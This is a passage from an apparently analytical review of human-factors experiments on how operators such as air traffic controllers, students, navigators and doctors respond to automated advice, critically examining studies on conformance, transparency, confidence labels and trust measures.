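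"Optimised" meant something different at each site because the researchers gave the algorithm different options. In Italy it advised a turn of about 15 degrees, 20 seconds into the scenario, with a target separation of 6.6 miles in scenario A and 7.7 in scenario B. In Sweden it advised a turn 96 to 114 seconds in, with targets of 10.7 and 10.5 miles. These results are odd for an algorithm meant to keep flights short, since a wider margin usually adds distance, but they probably reflect the options it had.

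The resulting instructions could call for very different turns. If two aircraft at equal speed would reach a crossing together, and one turns by θ degrees when it is d miles away, their minimum separation is 2 × d × sin(γ/2) × sin(θ/2), where γ is the angle between their paths. In scenario A, a 15-degree turn produces a separation of 6.6 miles if it starts about 45 miles from the crossing. If the aircraft fly at 480 knots and the advice comes 80 seconds later, they are about 34.5 miles from the crossing, and a separation of 10.7 miles requires a turn of about 32 degrees.

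The researchers generated all the advisories before the final sessions, so the advisor did not learn from controllers' responses or revise its proposal when they objected.

### Three displays

The simplest display showed the advised heading as a line. The second added the solution space diagram, and the third also added a short text that included the advisor's target separation.

Nunes and colleagues originally planned a text that compared solutions, for example by stating that one would take the aircraft less far off its route than another. Westin and colleagues describe the displays mainly as showing the target separation in increasing detail. A controller who reads that the advisor's target is 6.6 miles can compare this with their own preference, but does not learn why 6.6 miles might be better than 9.

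### Results by site and scenario

Westin and colleagues analysed Italy and Sweden separately. The table shows the main results for the three kinds of advice. The last row gives the average difference between the advisory's target separation and the separation produced by the controller's instruction.

| | Italy, scenario A | Italy, scenario B | Sweden, scenario A | Sweden, scenario B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
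| Optimised advice aimed for | 6.6 miles | 7.7 miles | 10.7 miles | 10.5 miles |
| Typical response | Optimised accepted as given; personal and group nudged | No significant difference | Personal accepted as given; optimised often nudged; group often nudged or turned the other way | Personal and group accepted as given; optimised often nudged or turned the other way |
| Agreement | Optimised above personal (p = .028) and group (p = .021) | No overall difference between kinds of advice | Personal (p = .003) and optimised (p = .002) above group | Personal and group above optimised (both p < .001) |
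| Rated similarity to own solution | Optimised highest | No significant difference | Personal and optimised above group | Personal and group above optimised |
| Change to separation | Personal 1.62 miles, group 1.52, optimised 0.54 | No significant difference | Personal 0.70 miles, group 1.45, optimised 2.02 | Largest for optimised |

The Swedish results for scenario A show that one measure of approval is not enough. Controllers agreed with the optimised advice about as much as with the personal advice, yet they changed the separation by an average of 2.02 miles for optimised advice and 0.70 miles for personal advice. They may have liked the choice of aircraft and direction but not the wide margin. However, the overall difference in these changes was only just significant (p = .046), and no two kinds of advice differed significantly.

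Conformance had other effects in individual scenarios. In Swedish scenario A, controllers responded significantly faster to personal advice than to group advice. In Italian scenario B, workload rose as the advice became less personal (p = .044), although the largest difference, between personal and optimised advice, was not significant on its own.

Westin and colleagues found no significant main effect of transparency on any measure for which they report a separate test. Transparency and conformance interacted only in their effect on agreement in Italian scenario B (p = .011). As the display showed more information, agreement with the group advice rose while agreement with the personal and optimised advice fell.

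The researchers had expected transparency to help most when the advice differed from the controller's own solution. The rise for group advice could fit that expectation, but the fall for optimised advice does not. The interaction appeared in only one of the four combinations of site and scenario, so it does not support a general rule that explanation makes up for low conformance.

### What the statistical tests can separate

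Westin and colleagues separately estimated the effects of the advice, the display and their interaction on agreement, workload, response time and changes to separation.

The study analysed acceptance, rated similarity and rated understanding with Friedman's test, which ranks each controller's responses to the nine combinations and compares the ranks across combinations. A significant result means that at least two combinations differ, but the difference could come from the advice, the display or a particular pairing of the two.

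Westin and colleagues then compared individual pairs of conditions. The significant differences were all between two kinds of advice shown with the same display, so they are evidence that the kind of advice mattered in those cases. They do not establish whether the display affected acceptance or understanding overall. Westin and colleagues could have tested that directly by averaging each controller's responses over the three kinds of advice and then comparing the three displays.

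The researchers therefore found no effect of transparency on four measures, but their samples were too small to rule out a moderate effect. This finding does not cover acceptance, which was one of the outcomes they most wanted to explain.

### Why the displays may have made little difference

Swedish controllers understood much of the advice even with the plainest display, which showed it only as a line. For personal advice shown this way, the middle half of their understanding ratings lay between 5 and 6 out of 6 in both scenarios, so richer displays could raise these ratings only slightly. Understanding varied more visibly with the kind of advice than with the display. Group advice seemed the least understandable in scenario A and optimised advice in scenario B, though no pairwise difference was significant.

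The order of the runs could also have made differences between the displays harder to detect. Each controller received the same kind of advice for the same conflict three times, once with each display. A controller who had read that the advisor was aiming for 10.7 miles could remember this when a similar conflict appeared with only the line. Disguising the scenarios reduced this risk, but an experienced controller might still have recognised the pattern.

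Controllers may also have been able to work out the separation without the text. Westin and colleagues based the simulator's support tools on those at the Maastricht control centre, including one for verifying separation. If controllers used that tool with the plain display, the three conditions differed less than intended.

The setting was simpler in other ways too. According to MAHALO's *Project Deliverables*, the simulator can model wind and delayed pilot responses, but the researchers left some of its capabilities unused to keep the experiment controlled. Fewer things could go wrong, so controllers had less need for an explanation.

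### When personal advice did not seem personal

The similarity ratings are a manipulation check for conformance. In Swedish scenario A, controllers recognised the personal advice as close to what they would have done. In Italian scenario A, they rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the personal advice, and the difference was significant with the plain display (p = .005). The "personal" advice did not feel personal to these controllers, so the check failed and the result there is not evidence against conformance in general.

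Poor personal models are an obvious cause, because the researchers had few solutions to work from and those solutions varied widely. The kinds of advice also differed less than their labels suggest. Westin and colleagues found that for some controllers and scenarios, the personal advice resembled the group or optimised advice, so controllers who accepted different kinds of advice could be accepting nearly the same turn.

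Another possibility is that the advice changed what controllers thought they would have done. In scenario A, nine of the 18 Italian controllers had left separations that averaged more than 2.5 miles from the optimised target of 6.6 miles. Their averages must have been above 9.1 miles, because an average below 4.1 would have broken the 5-mile minimum. If these nine had restored their usual margin and the other nine had changed nothing, the average change would have been at least 1.25 miles, but it was only 0.54. Many controllers apparently accepted a smaller margin than usual when given the optimised advice, and the group still rated this advice as the closest to their own solution.

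This is the trial's best evidence of reliance, because the manual sessions show what the controllers did without advice. CORDIS similarly suggests that controllers use an advisory as a reference point when forming their own judgement. But the controllers in the trial may have had other reasons for accepting a tighter margin. The advisory came early, which left time for a second turn, and the automated agent was handling the other traffic.

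Researchers could compare each advisory with the controller's recorded solutions instead of relying on ratings. They could score how well the two match on aircraft chosen, turn direction, timing and separation, then test which of these predicts acceptance. Westin and colleagues did this for separation.

### Preferred separation as a predictor

Westin and colleagues calculated the average separation each controller had kept when solving the conflict by hand. They split the controllers at each site into two equal groups by how close this average was to the target of the optimised advice.

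The clearest difference appeared in Italian scenario B with the fullest display. The median change to the advised separation was zero in the closer group and 2.57 miles in the farther group (p < .001). The closer group also accepted the optimised advice more readily (p = .014) and rated it as more like their own solution (p = .050).

In Swedish scenario B, with the same display, the closer group agreed with the optimised advice more than the farther group did (p = .031). Both groups thought its target of 10.5 miles was too generous. The closer group reduced it by a median of 1.05 miles and the farther group by 3.24 miles.

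Greater transparency tended to make the division between the groups clearer. In Italian scenario A, the farther group agreed more with the optimised advice than the closer group did when they saw only the line (p = .031). With the full display, the closer group agreed more, but the difference was not significant (p = .094). This may be because some controllers liked the small turn until they read how little separation it would leave.

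The evidence that the gap between the groups grew as the display showed more is only suggestive. Six of the eleven significant differences between the groups occurred with the fullest display, but four occurred with the plainest. Westin and colleagues do not report a test of whether the gap grew. Testing seven measures with three displays in four settings would also involve 84 comparisons, about four of which would be significant by chance.

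The division into two groups was also crude. In Italian scenario B, a controller whose average was 1.0 miles from the target could fall in the closer group and one at 1.1 miles in the farther group. Using each controller's exact distance would have kept more information.

The researchers also did not assign controllers their preferences. Those who left wide margins may have differed from the others in experience or general caution, and either could affect how they responded to advice. A stronger test would keep the aircraft, direction and timing the same and vary only the target separation. For example, the advice could be to leave the controller's usual separation, two miles more or two miles less, as long as every target stayed above the minimum.

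### Does personalisation help?

Personal advice received significantly more agreement than optimised advice in one of the four combinations of site and scenario, and significantly less in another. There was no significant difference in the other two. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes an advisory system more acceptable and easier to work with, which is a stronger claim than their results support. CORDIS more accurately reports that conformance mattered "but not in a uniform direction".

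The contrast between the two countries also does not show that Swedish controllers value personal advice more than Italian controllers do, because the optimised advice differed. The Swedish version came later than the Italian and aimed for a much wider margin. The Italian version appeared after 20 seconds, earlier than most of the personal advice, while the Swedish version appeared later than most of it. The project guidelines by Cocchioni and colleagues recommend giving advice before the operator has decided how to act. Even if both groups cared equally about conformance, Swedish controllers may have objected to a late interruption of their own plan, and Italian controllers may have welcomed an early suggestion.

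The evidence for a general rule about which combination of conformance and transparency works best is weak. The only significant interaction was in Italian scenario B, where agreement with personal advice fell as the display showed more. According to the same guidelines, highly conformal advice with low transparency brings the greatest benefits, on the grounds that controllers don't need reasons when the system is doing the right thing.

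According to another guideline, advice shaped by the group's preferences has no added benefit. In Swedish scenario B, however, controllers agreed with group advice significantly more than with optimised advice. Group advice did badly in scenario A, so its value seems to depend on the conflict and on how well the group's solutions represent the people using it.

The evidence suggests, more narrowly, that the separation an advisor aims for affects how controllers respond, and that controllers differ in how much separation they prefer. An advisor could take this into account without imitating a controller's every habit. Westin and colleagues suggest letting controllers tune some settings within a system that otherwise optimises its solutions, with target separation as the leading candidate. Nunes and colleagues had also been exploring a hybrid advisor that would balance conformal and optimised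 solutions. The trial did not include either approach.

A tunable margin would still need limits, because controllers who like wide margins would not necessarily choose the best ones. Cocchioni and colleagues therefore recommend checking personalised systems against performance targets, and they advise against making full imitation the goal.

### Did the trial include wrong advice?

MAHALO's *High-level questions* listed advisors working in a degraded mode among the conditions the project planned to study, but the published results do not include such a condition. Westin and colleagues do not describe any deliberately wrong advisories, and CORDIS discusses poorly functioning automation only as a thought experiment.

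All four optimised targets were above the 5-mile minimum. Westin and colleagues do not list the targets of the personal and group advisories, so it is harder to confirm that those were safe. Even if one was unsafe, the analysis did not separate responses to right and wrong advice, so the trial measured agreement and acceptance but not appropriate reliance.

Familiar advice with a plain display could produce the most overreliance when the advice is wrong, which limits the case for that combination.

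The trial provides little evidence about joint performance either. Westin and colleagues treat changes to the advised separation as a measure of performance. By this measure, a controller who accepts the advisory unchanged gets a perfect score of zero, while one who shortens an unnecessarily wide turn gets a worse score. They do not report losses of separation or the extra distance flown. The researchers could have compared both outcomes with and without advice, because the controllers had already solved the same conflicts by hand, although the lighter duties in the final phase would have complicated the comparison.

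Rejections are also difficult to interpret. Bonelli and colleagues report that the Italian controllers in the first simulation rarely rejected an advisory outright, but Westin and colleagues list rejection as an option only in the second. If the Italian controllers had no reject button, we can't tell from the rarity of rejections how willing they were to refuse advice.

### Should transparency aim for acceptance or an informed decision?

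Westin and colleagues initially expected transparency to increase acceptance, but after the trial they argued that increasing acceptance is the wrong aim. Good information should make operators more willing to follow a good solution and less willing to follow a poor one. In air traffic control, whether a solution is good also depends partly on the controller. A display should therefore help controllers understand the advice well enough to decide whether it suits the situation, even if they then accept less of it.

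On this view, a display can be useful even if its average effect on agreement is zero. Imagine that an advisor aims for a 6.6-mile margin and the display starts to show this. Nine controllers who like tight margins raise their agreement by 10 points, and nine who prefer 10 miles lower theirs by 10 points. Average agreement does not change, but all eighteen now have a better idea of what the advice would do.

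Cocchioni and colleagues adopted much of this position in their second set of guidelines, where they warn that more transparency may not increase acceptance or agreement. They also observe that controllers rejected some valid solutions only because these did not match their own way of deciding, and that assessing such solutions might add to their workload.

That observation complicates the argument, because a controller who sees the target of 6.6 miles and insists on 10 may be making only a partly informed choice. They know what the advisor intended, but they may not know that the wider turn adds several miles to the flight, or that the tighter one would have been just as safe. Showing the target alone lets controllers apply their habits more precisely. To reconsider a habit, they would need to see how each option affects flight distance and safety. Westin and colleagues recognise this and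 propose that future systems explain why their solution is better than the one the operator prefers.

If a display is meant to support informed decisions, researchers also need a test that it could fail. If higher, lower and unchanged acceptance can all count as success, the trial's results cannot support or refute the argument. Self-rated understanding is a weak substitute, because people can feel they understand an advisory and still misjudge its outcome. Researchers could instead ask controllers to estimate how far apart the aircraft will pass and how much distance the turn will add, then compare those estimates with what happens in the simulator.

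## Does transparency help operators tell right advice from wrong?

Transparency helps somewhat. In experiments that include wrong advice, people who see more of an advisor's reasoning usually follow more of its right advice but rarely catch more of its wrong advice. Most of this evidence comes from students at one university choosing between two uncrewed vehicles. The few experiments with professionals are more realistic but can't show that explanations helped anyone refuse wrong advice.

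### The uncrewed-vehicle task

Researchers at the University of Western Australia designed the displays for this task in consultation with the Australian defence authorities. In each mission, the participant sends one of two vehicles to search an area. A map scores each vehicle on travel time, how easily others could discover it, and fuel use. Lower scores are better, and the importance of each score varies between missions. Symbols on the map mark conditions such as rain or traffic. Each condition changes one of a vehicle's scores by a stated amount, but only if it lies on that vehicle's path.

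An advisor called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A and lists the other as Plan B. Participants follow the advice by choosing A and refuse it by choosing B. Because there are only two options, refusing wrong advice always gives the right answer, so the researchers can measure appropriate reliance directly.

Suppose travel time counts for 80 percent of the decision. A ground vehicle would arrive in 24 minutes. An aerial vehicle would normally arrive in 18, but a thunderstorm on its path adds 14 minutes, for a total of 32, so the ground vehicle is now the better choice. If the Recommender does not account for the storm, it will wrongly propose the aerial vehicle.

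The simplest display shows only how heavily the Recommender weighted each score. With it, the participant has to notice the storm, add 14 minutes to 18 and compare the result with 24. The most transparent display adds a bar chart of the Recommender's calculations, with a symbol above the bar for each condition it took into account. The aerial vehicle's bar would show 18 minutes and no storm symbol, so a participant who checks the chart against the map can see that the Recommender left out the storm.

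The researchers also included harmless errors, which changed a score but not the best choice. This kept participants from choosing Plan B whenever they spotted a mistake. After each mission, participants learned whether they and the Recommender had been right.

### More right advice followed, but no more wrong advice caught

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students 100 missions with each of these two displays. The Recommender was right 75 percent of the time.

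| | Plainer display | More transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (hit rate) | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice refused | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Criterion, c | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time to a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Joint performance, calculated from the first two rows | 82.5% | 86.5% |

(One table in the paper swaps the two hit rates. The figures here come from its more detailed table, which agrees with the statistical tests.)

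The usual effect size in these experiments is partial eta squared, where 0.06 counts as medium and 0.14 as large. It was 0.34 for the hit rate, 0.16 for sensitivity and 0.09 for decision time. The share of wrong advice that operators refused did not change measurably.

Participants' sensitivity did improve, even though they caught no more wrong advice. If they had only become more willing to agree, they would have followed more wrong advice too. But their criterion also shifted towards agreeing, which cancelled the gain they could have made on wrong advice. On these averages, participants with the improved sensitivity and the old criterion would have refused about 80 percent of wrong advice.

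Tatasciore and colleagues warn designers about this shift towards agreement. But if following wrong advice is as bad as refusing right advice, the best criterion for these participants with a 75 percent reliable advisor would have been about −0.51, so they were still slightly too reluctant to follow the advice. The shift becomes harmful if following wrong advice is more than about 1.3 times as bad as refusing right advice, which is likely in most safety-critical work.

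The design of the chart may also explain why participants caught no more errors. For each score, the chart outlines in green the vehicle that the Recommender considers better. When the Recommender has overlooked a storm, the chart can therefore make the wrong vehicle look convincingly better. The evidence of the error is a missing symbol, which participants will notice only if they also look at the map.

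In 20 practice missions without advice, the students chose correctly about 83 percent of the time. They did no better than that with the Recommender's advice on the plainer display. With the more transparent display, they outperformed both their own practice score and the Recommender's 75 percent. The comparison is rough because the practice missions came first, and the students would probably have improved without help.

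### Does it matter how often the advisor is wrong?

Transparency might be most useful when an advisor's track record is misleading. People may refuse too much advice from an advisor that is often wrong, and check too little of the advice from one that is rarely wrong. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* with 193 participants, mostly students. Each participant used a Recommender that was either 65 or 90 percent reliable, with one of two displays. The medium-transparency display showed the Recommender's final scores, and the high-transparency display also showed how it had calculated them.

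With the medium-transparency display, the hit rate was about one standard deviation lower for the less reliable Recommender than for the more reliable one. With the high-transparency display, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency prevented the underreliance that an unreliable advisor causes.

Some of the apparent underreliance may have been a failure to notice arithmetic mistakes. Besides responding to the advice, participants had to say whether the Recommender's information was accurate, and they scored a hit only if they got both answers right. A participant who correctly followed the advice but overlooked a harmless error therefore missed the hit without rejecting the advice. The less reliable Recommender presumably made more such errors, and the medium display made them harder to see.

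Transparency did not protect against overreliance. With the high-transparency display, participants refused 76 percent of wrong advice from the less reliable Recommender but only 65 percent from the more reliable one, compared with 67 percent from the more reliable one with the medium display. Participants may have stopped checking a system that was nearly always right, although the experiment did not record where they looked. The estimates are imprecise because the more reliable Recommender gave inaccurate information in only about 12 of 120 missions, and not all of those errors led to wrong advice.

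### Does the information improve the use of advice, or just the decision?

A chart of the vehicles' adjusted scores could help even someone who ignores the Recommender. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025, *Deciphering Automation Transparency*) separated this use from checking the advice by showing the same charts with and without a recommendation. Each of the 142 students completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. One group saw no chart, another saw final scores and a third also saw the calculations. The recommendations were right 82.5 percent of the time.

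Recommendations raised the share of correct choices from 85 to 89 percent. Among participants who had a recommendation, those who also had a chart chose correctly 91 percent of the time, about half a standard deviation better than those without the chart. Without a recommendation, the chart made no significant difference. This suggests that the chart helped people use the advice.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because the benefit of the chart did not differ significantly between the two situations (p = .28). A significant result in one situation and a non-significant result in the other do not show that the two differ. The groups with charts also had to state after each mission whether the information was accurate. This may have made them check more carefully, whereas the group without a chart had nothing to check.

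The recommendation itself may have slightly discouraged checking. Participants correctly judged the chart's accuracy 94 percent of the time without a recommendation and 93 percent with one. The difference was statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice.

Participants reached correct decisions faster when the chart showed the calculations as well as the final scores than when it showed only the scores. On average, they took 15.7 seconds with both, 19.9 seconds with only the final scores, and 14.2 seconds without a chart. To check a score, someone who can see the calculation only has to compare its parts with the map instead of working the score out again.

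### Letting people choose how much to see

Controllers in interviews and trials have asked for explanations on demand. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students and an 80 percent reliable Recommender. The researchers expected people to pay closer attention to information they had asked for.

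In the first experiment, students saw the weights and conditions for six seconds, rated the mission's difficulty and then chose a display. They chose the more transparent one for 39 percent of missions, mostly those they considered harder. Increasing the bonus lost for a wrong choice made no significant difference. In the second experiment, students could add the chart at any point during a mission and did so 43 percent of the time. Twenty-one of the 88 students never added it, and twelve always did.

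Letting students choose the display did not improve their sensitivity in either experiment. This is weak evidence against on-demand explanations in general, because the more transparent display did not significantly improve overall sensitivity here even when everyone had to use it. In the first experiment, students also had to choose before seeing the Recommender's advice, whereas an operator with a "Why?" button can usually see the advice first and ask for an explanation if it looks odd.

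Practice also seems to matter. In the second experiment, students who began with the more transparent display did no better in the first of three blocks than those who began with the plainer one, but in the last block their sensitivity was 0.60 standard deviations higher. A short trial could easily miss the benefit of a display that people need 100 missions to learn.

Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six of their group's experiments, including these two. On average, transparency improved the hit rate, sensitivity and decision time, and made participants more inclined to agree with the advice. It did not increase the share of wrong advice they rejected. The pooled result is more reliable than any single experiment's, but all six used nearly the same task.

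### Do confidence estimates help?

An advisor could also show how likely it is to be right. The 2024 experiment tested this by giving about half of the students a confidence label with each recommendation. The researchers told these students that "highly confident" advice was 90 percent certain and "somewhat confident" advice 60 percent certain, and these figures were accurate.

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
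|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice refused | 74% | 64% |
| Participants' criterion | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Best criterion, calculated from reliability and sensitivity | −0.22 | −1.22 |

Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped that a low-confidence label would prompt students to study the chart. The students did use the labels, since they followed advice labelled high-confidence more often, whether it was right or wrong. But their overall accuracy was no better than that of students without labels, and the more transparent display did not change this.

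The last two rows suggest that students responded well to the "somewhat confident" label but remained far too sceptical of "highly confident" advice. Even perfect use of the labels would have gained them little, since a person with a sensitivity of 1.9 improves only from about 86.4 to 88.0 percent accuracy by using the best criterion for each label instead of the best single criterion. Imperfect use would have produced a smaller gain, which the experiment could easily have missed.

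Confidence labels can be more useful when low-confidence advice is usually wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on pilots responding to ice on the aircraft. The system was right 89 percent of the time when its confidence was high and 25 percent when it was low. Pilots who saw its changing confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, which worked well on average but meant they also rejected some advice that was right.

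A ship-navigation experiment also found no benefit from showing confidence. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had 56 students steer a simulated ship away from another vessel, with advice from a system called Caskade. The half who saw a confidence percentage with each piece of advice followed 76.2 percent of correct advice to turn left or right, compared with 74.5 percent in the other half. They also followed more of the wrong advice, 60.6 percent compared with 51.3, though neither difference was significant. Each student received only eight pieces of wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable benefit or harm.

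The confidence percentages were also misleading. On the easiest encounters, Caskade was always right but displayed 75 to 80 percent confidence. On the hardest, it was right 7 times out of 12 and displayed 65 to 69 percent. A large difference in reliability therefore looked small, and even the lowest figure seemed high enough to justify following the advice. The results apply more to this poorly calibrated display than to confidence estimates in general.

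### Can instructions make an advisor more transparent?

Pharmer and colleagues also studied an explanation that people received before the task. International rules generally require one of two ships on a collision course to turn right and pass behind the other. In an earlier experiment by the same group, students often refused Caskade's advice to turn left, apparently because turning left broke this rule. The researchers therefore added the rule to Caskade's calculations, alongside safety and efficiency, and told 72 new students about the change.

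The new students followed 72 percent of correct turn advice in both directions combined, up from a reported 66 percent for turn advice in the earlier experiment. The researchers report that the rate for advice to turn left rose from 48 to 61 percent. They reason that students were more willing to break the rule once they knew the system had considered it.

This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the instructions. The researchers also changed the algorithm, and they compared two separate experiments instead of assigning students to one version or the other. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the earlier experiment. According to its introduction, students followed left-turn advice 63 percent of the time. If that is the correct baseline, the new instructions produced no improvement.

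The paper is also inconsistent about performance. The results section reports that ships passed farther apart than in the earlier experiment, but the general discussion says that the distances were equivalent and the expected improvement did not occur. The conclusion again claims a substantial benefit.

The students also could not tell right advice from wrong very well. They followed 72 percent of correct turn advice and 68 percent of wrong advice. The gap was wider in the later experiment on confidence, but students who followed supposedly wrong advice kept the ships more than twice as far apart as those who refused it. Unless the table's labels are reversed, following that advice was not a safety error. Caskade's score combined safety with efficiency and compliance with the rules, so some "wrong" advice may have been safe but inefficient.

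### Experiments with professionals

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 professional navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The experiment tested whether navigators understood what the system was doing. They need that understanding to catch its mistakes, but the experiment did not directly test whether they refuse wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues cite it as support for transparency, but also draw from it a warning about using transparent displays when decisions are urgent.

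*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes the results of three control-room experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson ran with licensed nuclear operators. In the first two, the displays showed what the automation was doing next to the plant components it controlled, and one experiment also added spoken messages. Operators responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations and completed more of their goals.

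In the third experiment, a system started up the whole plant by itself, and separate screens showed its past and current actions. With these screens, operators did not achieve more of their goals, detected fewer deviations and made fewer checks. They may not have had the capacity to watch both the plant and the system, and the extra screens may have drawn their attention away from the plant. The different results could come from where the information was placed or from the kind of automation, since both changed between experiments.

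The nuclear operators were supervising automation, so the experiments did not measure how often they followed right and wrong recommendations. An intensive-care experiment in London came closer to measuring this. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 doctors treat a mannequin in a simulated ward. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw what they believed was an AI system's recommendation and could change their prescription. The researchers had written all the recommendations, four safe and two unsafe for each doctor.

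The doctors also said whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92 percent for unsafe recommendations includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion. If letting a recommendation proceed counts as following it, the doctors' sensitivity was about 1.5 and their criterion about +0.2, so they leaned towards refusing advice, whereas the students had leaned towards following it.

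Human pressure had little effect. In one of the two unsafe cases, a researcher playing the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Only about 5 percent of these attempts succeeded.

The doctors' high refusal rate is encouraging, but the unsafe doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge could have made them easier to catch. The doctors had also just decided on their own doses, so a very different recommendation would have stood out. The 29 percent is harder to judge because nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient with sepsis, so some of the refusals may have been reasonable differences of medical opinion.

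Every recommendation came with four explanations, so the experiment has no comparison between doctors with and without them, but eye tracking gives some indication of whether they mattered. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the gaze of the 19 doctors whose recordings were usable. The doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. Nearly all of the increase was in looks at the recommendation itself. Each explanation received about 94 looks in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones. This difference was not significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real increase.

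Festor and colleagues also found that doctors did not look more at the patient's chart or monitor after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. The simplest interpretation is that they recognised a dangerous dose from what they already knew. The explanations would not have helped them much in checking the dose, because they included the factors that had most influenced the system and the past examples it had learned from. The uncrewed-vehicle display, by contrast, let participants compare the advisor's figures with the facts of the case.

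### What reviews of the evidence conclude

The 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues began with 1,714 search results and ended with 17 experiments. Twelve used non-experts, and only four used people with relevant expertise, two of them with ordinary drivers. The review grouped the experiments by what participants had to do:

| Task | Experiments | Main conclusion about transparency |
|---|---|---|
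| Respond to proposals | 6 | Better use of right and wrong proposals, with no added workload |
| Supervise automation and intervene | 5 | Moderate benefits, with exceptions |
| Only monitor automation | 6 | Unclear, with little data on performance |

Only one of the six experiments on proposals simulated air traffic control, and in it greater transparency came with fewer separation conflicts. In another, airline pilots checked proposed diversions less when they could see more of the system's reasoning. This could be efficiency or complacency, depending on whether the diversions they left unchecked were sound.

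The review could not combine the experiments' results numerically because they reported their statistics too differently. Counting favourable and unfavourable results gives a small experiment as much weight as a large one and does not show the size of any benefit.

Sargent, Walters and Wickens calculated average effects of transparency in a 2023 meta-analysis. Pharmer and colleagues report that it found transparency improved accuracy and speed and made people depend more on automation. But they call the accuracy benefit large in their introduction and small to medium in their discussion, so its size is unclear from their account.

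Some early experiments found that transparency helped people both accept right proposals and refuse wrong ones, but the later pooled analysis of six experiments from Western Australia supports only the first benefit. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people with more transparent displays refused wrong advice less often and were worse at telling it from right advice (lower sensitivity). Meta-analyses usually report average accuracy, which can rise even when people accept more wrong advice, because most of the advice in these experiments is right.

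### Why students benefited when controllers did not

Richer displays had no clear benefit for air traffic controllers in the ARTIMATION and MAHALO trials. These trials did not score responses to right and wrong advice separately, so they could not have detected the improvement in sensitivity found with students. The two sets of results therefore conflict less than they appear to, but several other differences between the studies probably matter too.

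The uncrewed-vehicle display is unusually good for checking advice. The researchers made the Recommender omit or miscalculate a condition that was also visible on the map, and the chart exposed those mistakes. Such a chart would not reveal every kind of failure. If a faulty sensor reported the wrong position for a storm, the map and the Recommender's calculation would contain the same error, so comparing them would not reveal it. A controller has a similar problem if the radar picture and the advisor both use the wrong altitude for an aircraft.

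Each mission also had an objectively correct answer, which the students learned afterward. Over 100 or more missions, they could learn to recognize the Recommender's errors. ARTIMATION's participants had one practice conflict with each display, and MAHALO's received 18 advisories in total. Their conflicts had no single correct solution to learn from.

Experience may reduce the benefit of transparency. Students who are right 83 percent of the time on their own can benefit from seeing the calculation. An experienced controller can often judge a conflict from the radar picture, just as the doctors seemed to recognise an unsafe dose without studying the explanations. But experts also know what to look for, and might use a good display better than students. None of these experiments gave students and experts the same task.

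The MAHALO analysis also had much less data. In the 2024 experiment, 131 students each received 75 pieces of right advice, or 9,825 in total, with each display. In the MAHALO analysis, 32 controllers each received six advisories, or 192 in total, with each display. Even if all 192 responses were independent, an increase in acceptance as large as the students', from 86 to 91 percent, would be only about one and a half standard errors, too small to detect reliably.

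Finally, the vehicles do not move while the student thinks. Each mission has a time limit, but the problem does not get worse while the student reads the chart, whereas aircraft keep closing on each other while a controller reads. In earlier experiments, the Western Australian group added time pressure or a second task. Tatasciore and colleagues report that transparency did not offset the harm these demands did to people's use of advice.

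Researchers could test these explanations by giving controllers wrong advice whose error they can detect. For example, an advisor might propose turning aircraft A right because its calculation left out a third aircraft climbing into the new path. One display would show only the turn, and another would also mark the aircraft included in the calculation. The trial would also need sound advice and errors that neither display could reveal. If controllers using the second display rejected more of the advice with visible errors but no more of the rest, the display would be helping them check the advice. If they rejected more advice of every kind, it would only have made them more cautious.

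## What do measures of trust, workload and understanding show?

Trust ratings can help explain why operators ignore an advisor, but they poorly predict whether operators will follow correct advice and refuse wrong advice. Ratings of workload and understanding also need support from other evidence, because operators may find a display tiring for reasons unrelated to the advice, or feel they understand an advisor whose next proposal they could not predict.

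### The most common trust questionnaire

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the best-known trust questionnaire in 2000. It asks people to rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is reliable".

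Researchers calculate a single score by subtracting each distrust rating from 8, so that a higher number always means more trust, and then averaging all twelve ratings. A controller who rates every trust statement 5 and every distrust statement 2 scores (7 × 5 + 5 × 6)/12, or 5.4.

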